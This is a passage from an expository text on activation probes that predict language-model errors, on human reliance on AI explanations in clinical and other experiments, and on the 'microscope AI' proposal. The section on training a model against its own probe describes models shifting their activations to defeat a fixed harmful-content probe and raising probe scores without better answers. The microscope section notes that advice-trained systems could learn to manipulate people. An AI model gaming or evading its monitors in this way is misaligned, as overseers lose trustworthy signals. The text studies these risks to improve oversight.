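A probe can work without anyone knowing what produces the signal, but researchers understand part of the mechanism for questions about people and places. In the question-only study, some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer, and those questions had the lowest scores. Questions about the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which were answered correctly, scored at the high end. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the probe measures something like confidence.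 They cite Ferrando and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to find directions in the activations of small Gemma models that reflect whether the model has knowledge of something and influence whether it refuses to answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fits these results. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and familiar names activate other features that suppress them. The model therefore answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines when the name is invented. The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact requested is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write.

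This knowledge suggests where a probe is likely to fail. If its score partly reflects how familiar a name is, the score should be too high for obscure facts about famous people. In the question-only study, for example, Mistral 7B gave 1892 instead of 1882 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, and the probe's score was among the highest for any wrong answer. One example is weak evidence, but a team could collect a few hundred such questions and measure the probe's accuracy on them separately, as with X-rays that show a chest drain. The team might then send such questions to review regardless of the probe's score.

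Familiarity might also explain why the probe failed on word problems, though nobody has shown this. These problems mention ordinary people and objects, but answering them correctly depends on the calculation.

### Choosing a threshold

The AUROC describes how well a probe ranks answers, but a user needs to know how many of the accepted answers will be right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A threshold on the probe's score accepts 470 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones:

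| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 470 | 30 | 500 |
| Sent to review | 230 | 270 | 500 |
| All answers | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Of the accepted answers, 94% are right, compared with 70% of all answers. If a review costs 5 and an accepted error costs 100, at least 95% of accepted answers must be right, so a team with those costs would need a stricter threshold.

This invented probe is also better than many real ones. Its results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.89 if the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 that accepted the same 30 wrong answers would accept only about 260 right ones. About 90% of its accepted answers would be right, and about 710 of the 1,000 answers would go to review.

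Now suppose users start asking harder questions and the model gets only 400 out of 1,000 right. If the probe still accepts 67% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, it accepts about 269 right answers and 60 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right falls from 94% to about 82%, and twice as many errors get through, even though the probe and threshold are the same.

The odds correction used for disease prevalence gives the same 82%, because the odds that an answer is right have fallen by a factor of 3.5. This correction requires knowing how often the model is right on the new questions. The team could estimate this to within about 7 percentage points by checking a random sample of 200 answers.

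The correction also assumes the probe separates right from wrong answers as well on the new questions as on the old ones. David found a lower AUC on hard problems than on easy ones, so the true share could be below 82%. The team should therefore label enough of the new answers to measure accuracy above the threshold directly.

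## Checking that an activation probe adds information

A probe that predicts errors well may still not be worth building, because the same information may be available without looking inside the model. Before relying on a probe, a team should compare it with signals that are easier to obtain, using the same questions.

### Cheaper signals to try first

| Signal | What a team needs |
|---|---|
| Question difficulty | Facts about the question, such as its length and subject |
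| Answer length and wording | The text of the answer |
| Token probability | The probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote |
| Output margin | The model's scores for two candidate answers, such as yes and no |
| Repeated sampling | Several answers to the same question |
| Stated confidence | One more question, asking the model how sure it is |

A probe can score well just by recognising hard questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness over features of the question by at most about 3 percentage points. *HARISSA* (2026) found a larger benefit from a probe that read the activations before the model answered. On every task, the probe beat a classifier given only the question. A question-only classifier can learn which questions are hard in general, but not which ones this particular model can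 answer.

Answer length is another strong signal. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that it reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one set of mathematics problems. Counting words like "maybe" and "wait" scored 0.807 on another set, but only 0.474 after the researchers removed the effect of length. A probe could also be detecting length, since *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that activations carry information about how much the model has left to write.

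Studies differ on whether probes predict errors better than token probability does. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small models on 500 trivia questions. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, average token probability predicted errors better than the best probe did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 0.752 for token probability and 0.671 for the probe. But these probes read only the start of each response. Orgad and colleagues' probes, which read the exact answer, beat token probabilities. Stated confidence can do about as well as token probability. For Gemma 3 27B's trivia answers, Kumaran and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for token probability. To be useful on questions like those, a probe has to beat 0.76 rather than the 0.5 expected from chance.

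To measure what a probe adds, a team can fit one predictor on easily computed signals and another on the same signals plus the probe's score, then compare them on new questions. The result can depend on how the predictors are built. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes an early version of this test that compressed 24,576 activation values together with a handful of surface features. The surface features kept almost no weight, so they had almost no effect on the combined predictor.

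### A model that always answered yes

The output margin can contain most of the information that a probe finds. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested language models on whether a candidate conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered yes every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

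A linear probe on the same model separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 when tested on logical structures that were not in its training data. Word overlap between the premises and the conclusion gave an AUC of only 0.759.

It looks as if the model knew the answers and failed to give them. But most of the information had reached the model's output. Before choosing a word, a language model gives every possible token a score, and the margin is the difference between two of these scores:

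m = score(yes) − score(no)

If the model has to choose between "yes" and "no", it answers "yes" when the margin m is above zero. Because m was positive for every item, valid or invalid, the model never answered "no". The margin still separated valid from invalid items with an AUC of 0.887, without a probe or any training.

Suppose the margin m is 3.5 for a valid conclusion and 2.4 for an invalid one. The model answers yes to both because both margins are positive. Subtracting 2.93, the correction that Villuri and colleagues calculated, gives 0.57 and −0.53, which makes both answers right. The correction raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0% on structures they had not used to choose it. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, mainly by shifting the margins in the same way. The correction worked less well when the researchers reworded the question, so a team would need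 to recalculate it for each prompt.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's own answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy from the margin with a corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model partly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". Reading the margin avoids that problem. The probe's advantage at 8B was 0.008, so it would add very little for anyone who can see that model's output scores. The probe still added something at 4B, where it gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 items the model got wrong.

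When the researchers removed the premises and showed the model only the conclusion, a probe still reached 0.817. Many invalid conclusions evidently looked implausible by themselves, so the original probe's high score also does not show that it relied only on logic.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose a model whose answers say little about what is true.

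| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated output | High | High | Correcting the threshold |
| Concealed knowledge | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the activations |
| Absent knowledge | Low | Low | Neither |

Qwen3-0.6B's main problem on the logic task was miscalibration, but the gap of 0.076 suggests that its output also lacked a little of the information in its activations.

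The researchers found a case of absence in a puzzle about an ant that moves around a grid. The model had to say whether the ant ended at a given position, and wrong positions were chosen to look no different from right ones. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the probe recovered almost nothing. On paths of two or three moves, the scores were 0.587 and 0.704. The model had worked out part of the answer on these shorter paths, but some of that did not reach the output. A low probe score shows only that a linear probe found little, and a more complex one might do better.

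Sometimes the output ranks the answers backwards. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports the same kind of failure in six open models that judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Probes separated the texts well, but the models' answers often ranked them backwards.

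A team with labelled examples could correct inverted scores by reversing them, but the reversal might not work on other kinds of text. After Laubrock trained a model on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, the model's judgements improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages.

### When the answer's appearance is enough

A one-word reply contains little information beyond the verdict. In most studies of probes, however, the model writes freely, so the text itself may show whether the answer is right. Villuri and colleagues tested this by asking models to write the conclusions themselves. They compared probes with ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

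When answers were graded by keyword matching, the ten features scored 0.870 on new structures and the probes scored 0.856. When two AI judges graded the answers instead, the features scored 0.947 and the 4B model's probe 0.818 under a strict standard, and 0.970 and 0.837 under a lenient one. Combining the features with the probe did not improve the score.

Keyword matching also marked too many answers as correct, accepting 15.7% of them when the judges accepted 5.5%. A probe trained on such labels partly learns to predict which answers contain the keywords, and it can still pass a test on new questions if the same faulty method labels the answers in that test.

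These models often failed by writing fragments or unfinished conclusions, which are easy to spot. The ten features would probably help less with a stronger model whose wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. The result is a good reason to include such a baseline in every study, but it is weak evidence that probes add nothing when errors are hard to spot.

### What remains after the controls

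Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules out question difficulty as the explanation for a probe's success. Kirin did this with a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. The model solved logic puzzles, and the probe read only the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. Across different questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.683, about the same as the 0.681 from token probabilities and facts about the question. But in 73 pairs of answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the other signals.

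So the probe detected more than difficulty, but it may not have detected anything that was missing from the text. A simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs. The probe and the classifier both seem to have detected haste in the model's response. In a larger set of pairs, the probe chose correctly 76% of the time when the model reached the wrong answer first, and 52% of the time otherwise, which is no better than guessing. On school mathematics problems, it chose correctly in 53% of pairs, too close to 50% to show any effect.

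Kirin also gave the low-compute predictor four finished answers to each question, along with how much they agreed. The early probe then did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to accept. The probe's remaining advantage is that it can raise a warning before the model has written four full answers.

Kumaran and colleagues controlled for wording in their trivia study. The words and lengths of the question and answer predicted Gemma's verdict on its own answer with an AUROC of only 0.564, compared with 0.986 for the probe. A combination of token probability, stated confidence and whether the answer was correct reached 0.908. This is strong evidence that the probe captures information the other signals lack. The probe was less accurate at predicting whether Gemma's changes to 856 wrong answers would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.614, but the model's other signals did no better than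 guessing.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* offers a reason for this difference. The model itself determines whether it refuses a question, so its activations must contain that decision at some point. The correctness of an answer also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. In the study, activations were 7.4 points better than the wording of the question at predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up.

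The largest reported remainder comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They asked three models about 1,700 obscure facts, such as who manufactured a certain vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For every question they calculated

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

where each pair contains one right and one wrong answer, and a method ranks the pair correctly if it scores the right answer higher. One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW makes an engine called the B58. With two right and four wrong candidates, there were eight pairs. The best output-based method was to ask the model whether a candidate was correct and read the probability of "True". It ranked five pairs correctly, so K was 0.625. The probe ranked all eight correctly. That is a relative gap of 60%, because 1 is 60% more than 0.625.

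The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap, because K depends only on ranking. But some of the gap may be due to training, since the probe was trained on marked answers to the same four kinds of question and the output-based methods were not.

The practical gain was much smaller. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to add that answer to the list, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't do that.

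### New wording, new topics and new versions

A probe that beats every baseline on one dataset may lose its advantage on another. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, but the probes still became less accurate as the statements grew less like ordinary text. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell even more when the model was asked directly whether a statement was true. The researchers conclude that the model's internal distinction between true and false depends on familiar wording, in which case better probes won't solve the problem.

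Transfer between tasks can also work in only one direction. Kumaran and colleagues trained one probe on trivia and another on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The trivia probe scored 0.587 on the sentence task, but the sentence probe scored 0.934 on trivia.

Updating the model can also make a probe's threshold wrong, even if the probe still ranks answers equally well. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), correctness probes fitted to early training checkpoints of an 8B model had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77 on later ones, so their rankings remained informative after much more training. But an update can still shift the scores. Suppose a probe's scores average 2 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and users accept answers that score above 1. They will accept about 16% of wrong answers. If an update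 adds 1 to every score, the AUROC stays the same, but users will accept half of the wrong answers.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines this kind of shift in probes that flag unwanted prompts. Fine-tuning a model for safety changed the probes' error rates at a fixed threshold more than general fine-tuning did. A team should therefore recheck the threshold after any update, even if the AUROC looks unchanged.

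Differences in how the software runs the same model matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that changing the batch size or numerical precision altered fewer than one in a thousand of the probe's verdicts when it read the prompt. Verdicts changed more often while the model was generating text, but almost only when the model had produced different words.

### Information that the model does not use

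Activations can contain information that has no effect on the answer. A probe may still use that information, because its training picks out any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not later parts of the network respond to it. In Kumaran and colleagues' corruption experiment, restoring the activations at the line break recovered about 74% of Gemma's ability to detect errors. Restoring them at two later positions recovered none, although probes could predict the model's verdict from the activations there too.

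Attempts to correct answers using a probe have also failed. Roy and colleagues added their probe's direction to the activations of seven models, at six strengths each, and this corrected no wrong answers. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction and found no consistent improvement. Either the models do not use these directions to produce their answers, or the interventions were too crude to work.

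A signal can help someone decide whether to accept an answer even if it doesn't cause the answer to be right or wrong. If low scores reliably go with wrong answers, sending low-scoring answers to review will catch errors, whatever the reason for the correlation.

The signal a probe reads may stop predicting whether the model's answers are correct. If the model doesn't use the signal, an update can weaken or remove it without making the answers worse, so accuracy tests would not reveal the change. The signal may also track something else, such as a short answer or a familiar name, that happens to correlate with correctness in the probe's training data. In that case the probe is itself a Clever Hans predictor, relying on a coincidental cue. Ablation can show whether the model depends on the signal, but testing whether the signal still predicts errors requires new answers marked as right or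 wrong.

### Training a model on its own probe

If developers train a model by rewarding answers that a good probe scores highly, the scores can rise without the answers improving. Suppose the probe reads a single number from the model's activations, usually 3 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones, and accepts any answer for which the number is above 2. Training could improve the answers, or it could just add 2 to the number every time. Either change would earn more reward, but after the second, the number for a typical wrong answer would be 3, so the probe would accept it.

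*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that when models were trained against a fixed probe for harmful content, their activations shifted across the probe's boundary and it stopped working. When the researchers kept refitting the probe, its direction turned by as much as 90 degrees, which shows how outdated the original had become.

A probe that helps people decide when to rely on a model is safest if it isn't used to train that model. Developers who do train on a probe should set aside answers, labeled correct or incorrect, that neither the model nor the probe has learned from. After each update, they should check how many of the incorrect answers the probe still scores above the threshold.

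## How people use explanations when they decide

A probe's score estimates whether an answer is right, but a person given an explanation has to work out from it whether to accept the answer. To find out how well people do this, researchers give them advice that is sometimes wrong and record when they follow it.

### Two rates to count separately

Final accuracy can be misleading in these experiments. If a model is right more often than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy, even if they cannot tell its good advice from its bad. Researchers therefore need two rates: the share of correct outputs that people accept (A) and the share of wrong outputs that they override (O). If there are only two possible answers and the model is right with probability p, then

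final accuracy = pA + (1 − p)O

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and people accept 70% of its correct outputs and override 40% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 62.5%. If an explanation raises their acceptance of both correct and wrong outputs by 10 percentage points, they accept 80% of the correct outputs but override only 30% of the wrong ones, and their accuracy rises to 67.5%. In a group of cases where a shortcut misleads the model and it is right only 25% of the time, the same change lowers their accuracy from 47.5% to 42.5%.

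The sum of A and O roughly measures judgement. It is 100% for someone who accepts at random, however often they accept, and 200% for someone who is always right. In the example, it is 110% both before and after the explanation.

### More acceptance without better judgement

A preregistered experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, produced almost exactly this result. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which judged 75% of the listings correctly. Some people saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

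| What people saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% on the main measure, the share of decisions that were correct. But the sum of the two rates hardly changed, so people accepted more advice without getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. If they had accepted all the advice, 75% of their decisions would have been correct.

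Showing people the model's separate verdicts made a difference only when the verdicts agreed. People who saw the agreement accepted more of the correct advice (80.0%, compared with 70.8% for people who didn't see it) but overrode less of the wrong advice (25.0%, compared with 37.5%). Agreement was not evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen listings on which the model was equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed.

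Explanations can also increase reliance without making people more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, and people's accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Clinicians and heatmaps

In medicine, people hope that doctors will notice when a model relies on the wrong information. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a study published in JAMA in 2023, which the University of Michigan describes in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. The nine included two cases without AI advice, three with advice from a reasonably accurate model and three with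 advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps, although the heatmaps for the age-biased model highlighted bones outside the lungs. The difference of about 2 points between the biased models with and without heatmaps could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is possible, but the heatmaps clearly did not restore the lost accuracy.

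Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

Doctors may not look more closely at explanations when an AI's advice is unsafe. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tracked the eyes of 19 intensive-care doctors as they chose drug doses for a simulated patient. The doctors looked at the AI screen much more when its advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, compared with 704 when it was safe). Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference too small to establish with 19 doctors.

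The best evidence about what a heatmap adds to a prediction comes from Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They asked 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to distinguish glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from lower-grade tumours on 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons judged each scan three times. Their average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% after seeing a model's prediction, and 88.5% after also seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap for that prediction. The improvement after seeing the heatmap was not statistically significant. The model alone was right on 88.0% of the scans.

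Pooling all 759 decisions and dividing them by whether the model was right gives the number of correct diagnoses at each stage:

| Stage | Model right (670 decisions) | Model wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 576 (86%) | 50 (56%) |
| After the prediction | 612 (91%) | 42 (47%) |
| After the heatmap | 616 (92%) | 43 (48%) |

The prediction helped the neurosurgeons when the model was right and misled them when it was wrong. The heatmaps prompted only 13 changes, nine of them correct. On balance, the heatmaps recovered one of the eight correct diagnoses lost because of the predictions.

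In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a benefit. That figure probably overstates how much explanations contribute, because the review's examples of a benefit include the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, and nearly all of that rise came before they saw a heatmap. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that explanations did, two found that explanations made matters worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

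Clinicians' opinions of explanations were much more favourable, and trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it. But opinions are a poor substitute for the two rates. In a text-classifier experiment reported in *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), explanations changed how predictable the system felt to people but not how well they predicted its outputs.

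### Explanations that make errors cheap to find

In the two successful safety studies in the review, doctors had to compare alternatives. One study showed them the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases. The studies involved only 10 and 16 clinicians, but a larger set of experiments suggests why some explanations work and others don't.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the answer without checking it. To test this, the researchers asked people to find the way out of a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first study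 also saw the AI's route highlighted, and the route passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 cells, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits and made more correct decisions. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving a maze of that size alone. In later studies, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and also fell when correct answers earned more money.

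The accept-or-review rule similarly implies that an explanation must expose errors as well as be quick to read. With the earlier costs of 5 for a check and 100 for an error, checking was worthwhile below p = 0.95. An explanation that cuts the cost of a check to 1 raises this threshold to 0.99. But if this check catches only one error in ten, the threshold falls to 0.90, because 1 − 1/(0.1 × 100) = 0.90. A continuous route that crosses no wall proves that the exit is right, whereas a heatmap over the lungs does not prove that the patient has pneumonia. The maze experiments were also unusually favourable because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake.

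Step-by-step reasoning from a language model may also give doctors something to check, even if it does not describe how the model reached its diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others had advice from GPT-4, an older model, as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

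The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. Their own figures support this only weakly:

- Asking for reasoning also made GPT-4 more accurate, at 80% compared with 75%.
- When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with reasoning and 30.6% without it.
- The reasoning had no significant effect on the cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format.

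A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the reasoning. The reasoning may have helped radiologists accept correct advice without making them accept more wrong advice, which would be an improvement in judgement. The list of five did badly on this measure, as radiologists followed its first suggestion at least 63% of the time when that suggestion was wrong.

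Specific evidence might also help people give up their own mistakes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. Each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. The researchers did not assign the explanations at random, so the difference could have another cause, such as easier questions producing better explanations.

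Players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. Citing evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both players' choices and correct answers. A system that has learned to quote the question could therefore persuade people without being correct.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

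Some designers try to make people think harder before they accept advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on such measures, including a delay before the explanation appears. People accepted fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer correct ones. In the used-car experiment, acceptance rose overall instead, and neither change is evidence of better judgement. People also performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a hospital might find such measures hard to keep in place.

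A similar idea is to ask people to commit to their own answer first, as both the neurosurgeons and the quiz teams did. The quiz teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. The neurosurgeons made the same mistake in 8 of the 626 cases they had first got right, but the model was wrong in only 50 of those cases, so it misled them in 16% of the cases where it could have. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so neither shows whether deciding first helped. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy only if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis.

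### Explanations for users or for specialists

These results suggest that users should see an explanation when it lets them check the output quickly and conclusively. For example, a doctor can read a sentence quoted from a patient's record and see whether it supports the model's claim. A heatmap that takes expertise to interpret is probably more useful to specialists who examine the model before release.

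Specialists can look at hundreds of heatmaps instead of three. With the age-biased model, they would probably have noticed that the maps kept highlighting bone, confirmed the problem by intervention, and withdrawn the model before any clinician saw its advice. For a less serious fault, they could restrict the model's use or correct its scores, so that a clinician would receive either no output or a reliable probability. Mishra and colleagues similarly recommend telling users how reliable the advice is, and cite studies in which this helped.

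The probability has to be well calibrated, though. When quiz teams chose an answer because of the AI systems' confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Specialists can also miss faults that affect a single case. For instance, a clinician who sees that a prediction depends mainly on a patient's recorded weight may know that somebody typed the weight incorrectly. No general limit would catch that error, so some explanations are worth showing even when specialists have set good limits.

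None of these studies directly compared the two approaches. A suitable experiment would use a model with a known shortcut and randomly assign clinicians to one of three groups. The first would see only predictions, and the second would also see explanations. The third would see predictions with limits or calibrated scores that specialists had derived from the same explanations. For each case, the clinicians could use the output or investigate further, much as people do in a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The researchers would need enough cases where the shortcut misleads the model to measure both rates in those cases, and they would have to account for the specialists' time.

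## Extracting a model's knowledge instead of using the model

In most of the uses of insight described so far, people keep running the model. A more radical option, called microscope AI, is to find out what the model has learned, then act on that knowledge without the model. The people who proposed this were worried about systems much more powerful than an X-ray classifier. But with any model, people who understand what its outputs rest on can ask whether they still need the outputs.

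### The microscope proposal

Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), written when Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Developers would train a model to predict a large body of data, inspect its internals to find out what it had learned, and use those findings to decide what to do. Olah gave Google Translate as an example. People normally use it for its translations, but a microscope for inspecting the model would give them access to its knowledge of language.

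In a comment on the post, Olah called the account a fairly accurate description of his views. He wrote that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

### The case for not deploying

A deployed model affects the world through its outputs, including ones nobody understands. It cannot steer events through outputs that people never act on. But developers who train a system to give useful advice may reward it for whatever people find convincing, and a capable system could learn to manipulate people. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Hubinger's post, argued that the important safety feature of a microscope is that the model does not work out the consequences of its own outputs.

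Not deploying the model also makes partial understanding less dangerous. Suppose people understand 60% of what a model does. If they deploy it, the 40% they don't understand still affects its outputs, but that part has no effect if they use only the knowledge they have extracted. They can also test that knowledge with experiments before acting on it, and it stays the same when developers retrain the model.

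The protection is incomplete, however. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that developers still have to train a microscope model, so they need a safe training procedure. The model can also influence the world if its internals mislead the people who study them. And if AI agents study the internals, as in the recent studies of neurons, people are relying on the agents' outputs instead of the model's.

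The main objection is that a group that refuses to deploy its models may lose out to one that does. Hubinger reports that Olah generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and put more hope in other uses of interpretability, above all auditing models before deployment. But Hubinger suggested that with very good tools, a group far ahead of its rivals might be able to keep using microscopes for quite some time.

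### Facts about the model and facts about the world

People who want to replace a model have to extract nearly everything that makes it perform well, but to decide when to rely on it they need to know only what separates its sound outputs from its unsound ones. For example, someone who knows that the pneumothorax network relies on chest drains can send films without drains to review. Replacing the network would require a description of how to recognise a collapsed lung, complete enough for a person or a simpler program to follow. So far, researchers have come close to complete accounts only for very small networks.

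Unlike a guide to when to rely on a model, knowledge extracted from the model must be true of the world, not only of the model. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue that interpretability explains the model, which may not have learned how the world works. They cite a study in which models trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths accurately but had not learned Newtonian mechanics.

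Examples from biology are mixed. Features in a protein model matched binding sites that biologists already knew, but circuits in models of single cells reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. Someone hoping to learn about gene regulation from such a model would be disappointed or misled. The finding still helps in deciding when to rely on the model, because it is a reason to doubt the model's predictions about what happens when a drug switches a gene off.

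*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis that researchers should test with new data or experiments. Posner and colleagues doubt that people can extract good explanations after ordinary training, and want developers to build models around reusable mechanisms from the start. Readable models like the pneumonia GA2M also make extraction unnecessary.

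### How accurate the extracted rules must be

The worked example in the section on limits gives a way to compare the two approaches. With a review costing 5 and an accepted error 100, accepting 80 cases in 100 and reviewing the other 20 cost 340. Now suppose a team extracts rules from the model and applies them to all 100 cases without review. If the rules are right with probability q, the cost is

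100 × (1 − q) × 100

This is less than 340 only if q is above 0.966, so the rules have to be right on more than 96.6% of cases.

The model was right on only 92% of cases. Rules that copied its knowledge perfectly would cost 800, so the rules have to be better than the model they came from. They can be, because people can reject a rule that makes no sense. But as the asthma term showed, rejecting a shortcut doesn't provide the evidence that should replace it. If the rules matched the model's 97% on the 80 sound cases, they would also have to be right on more than 95% of the other 20, where the model was right on 72%.

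A fairer comparison would have staff review those 20 cases under both approaches. The rules then cost the same as the guided model if they are right on 97% of the remaining 80 cases. If they are right on 95%, the total cost is 500, the same as reviewing everything, so losing two percentage points of accuracy during extraction would cancel the whole saving. The comparison leaves out the one-time cost of extracting the rules and the ongoing cost of running and monitoring the model.

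### When the guide misses a shortcut

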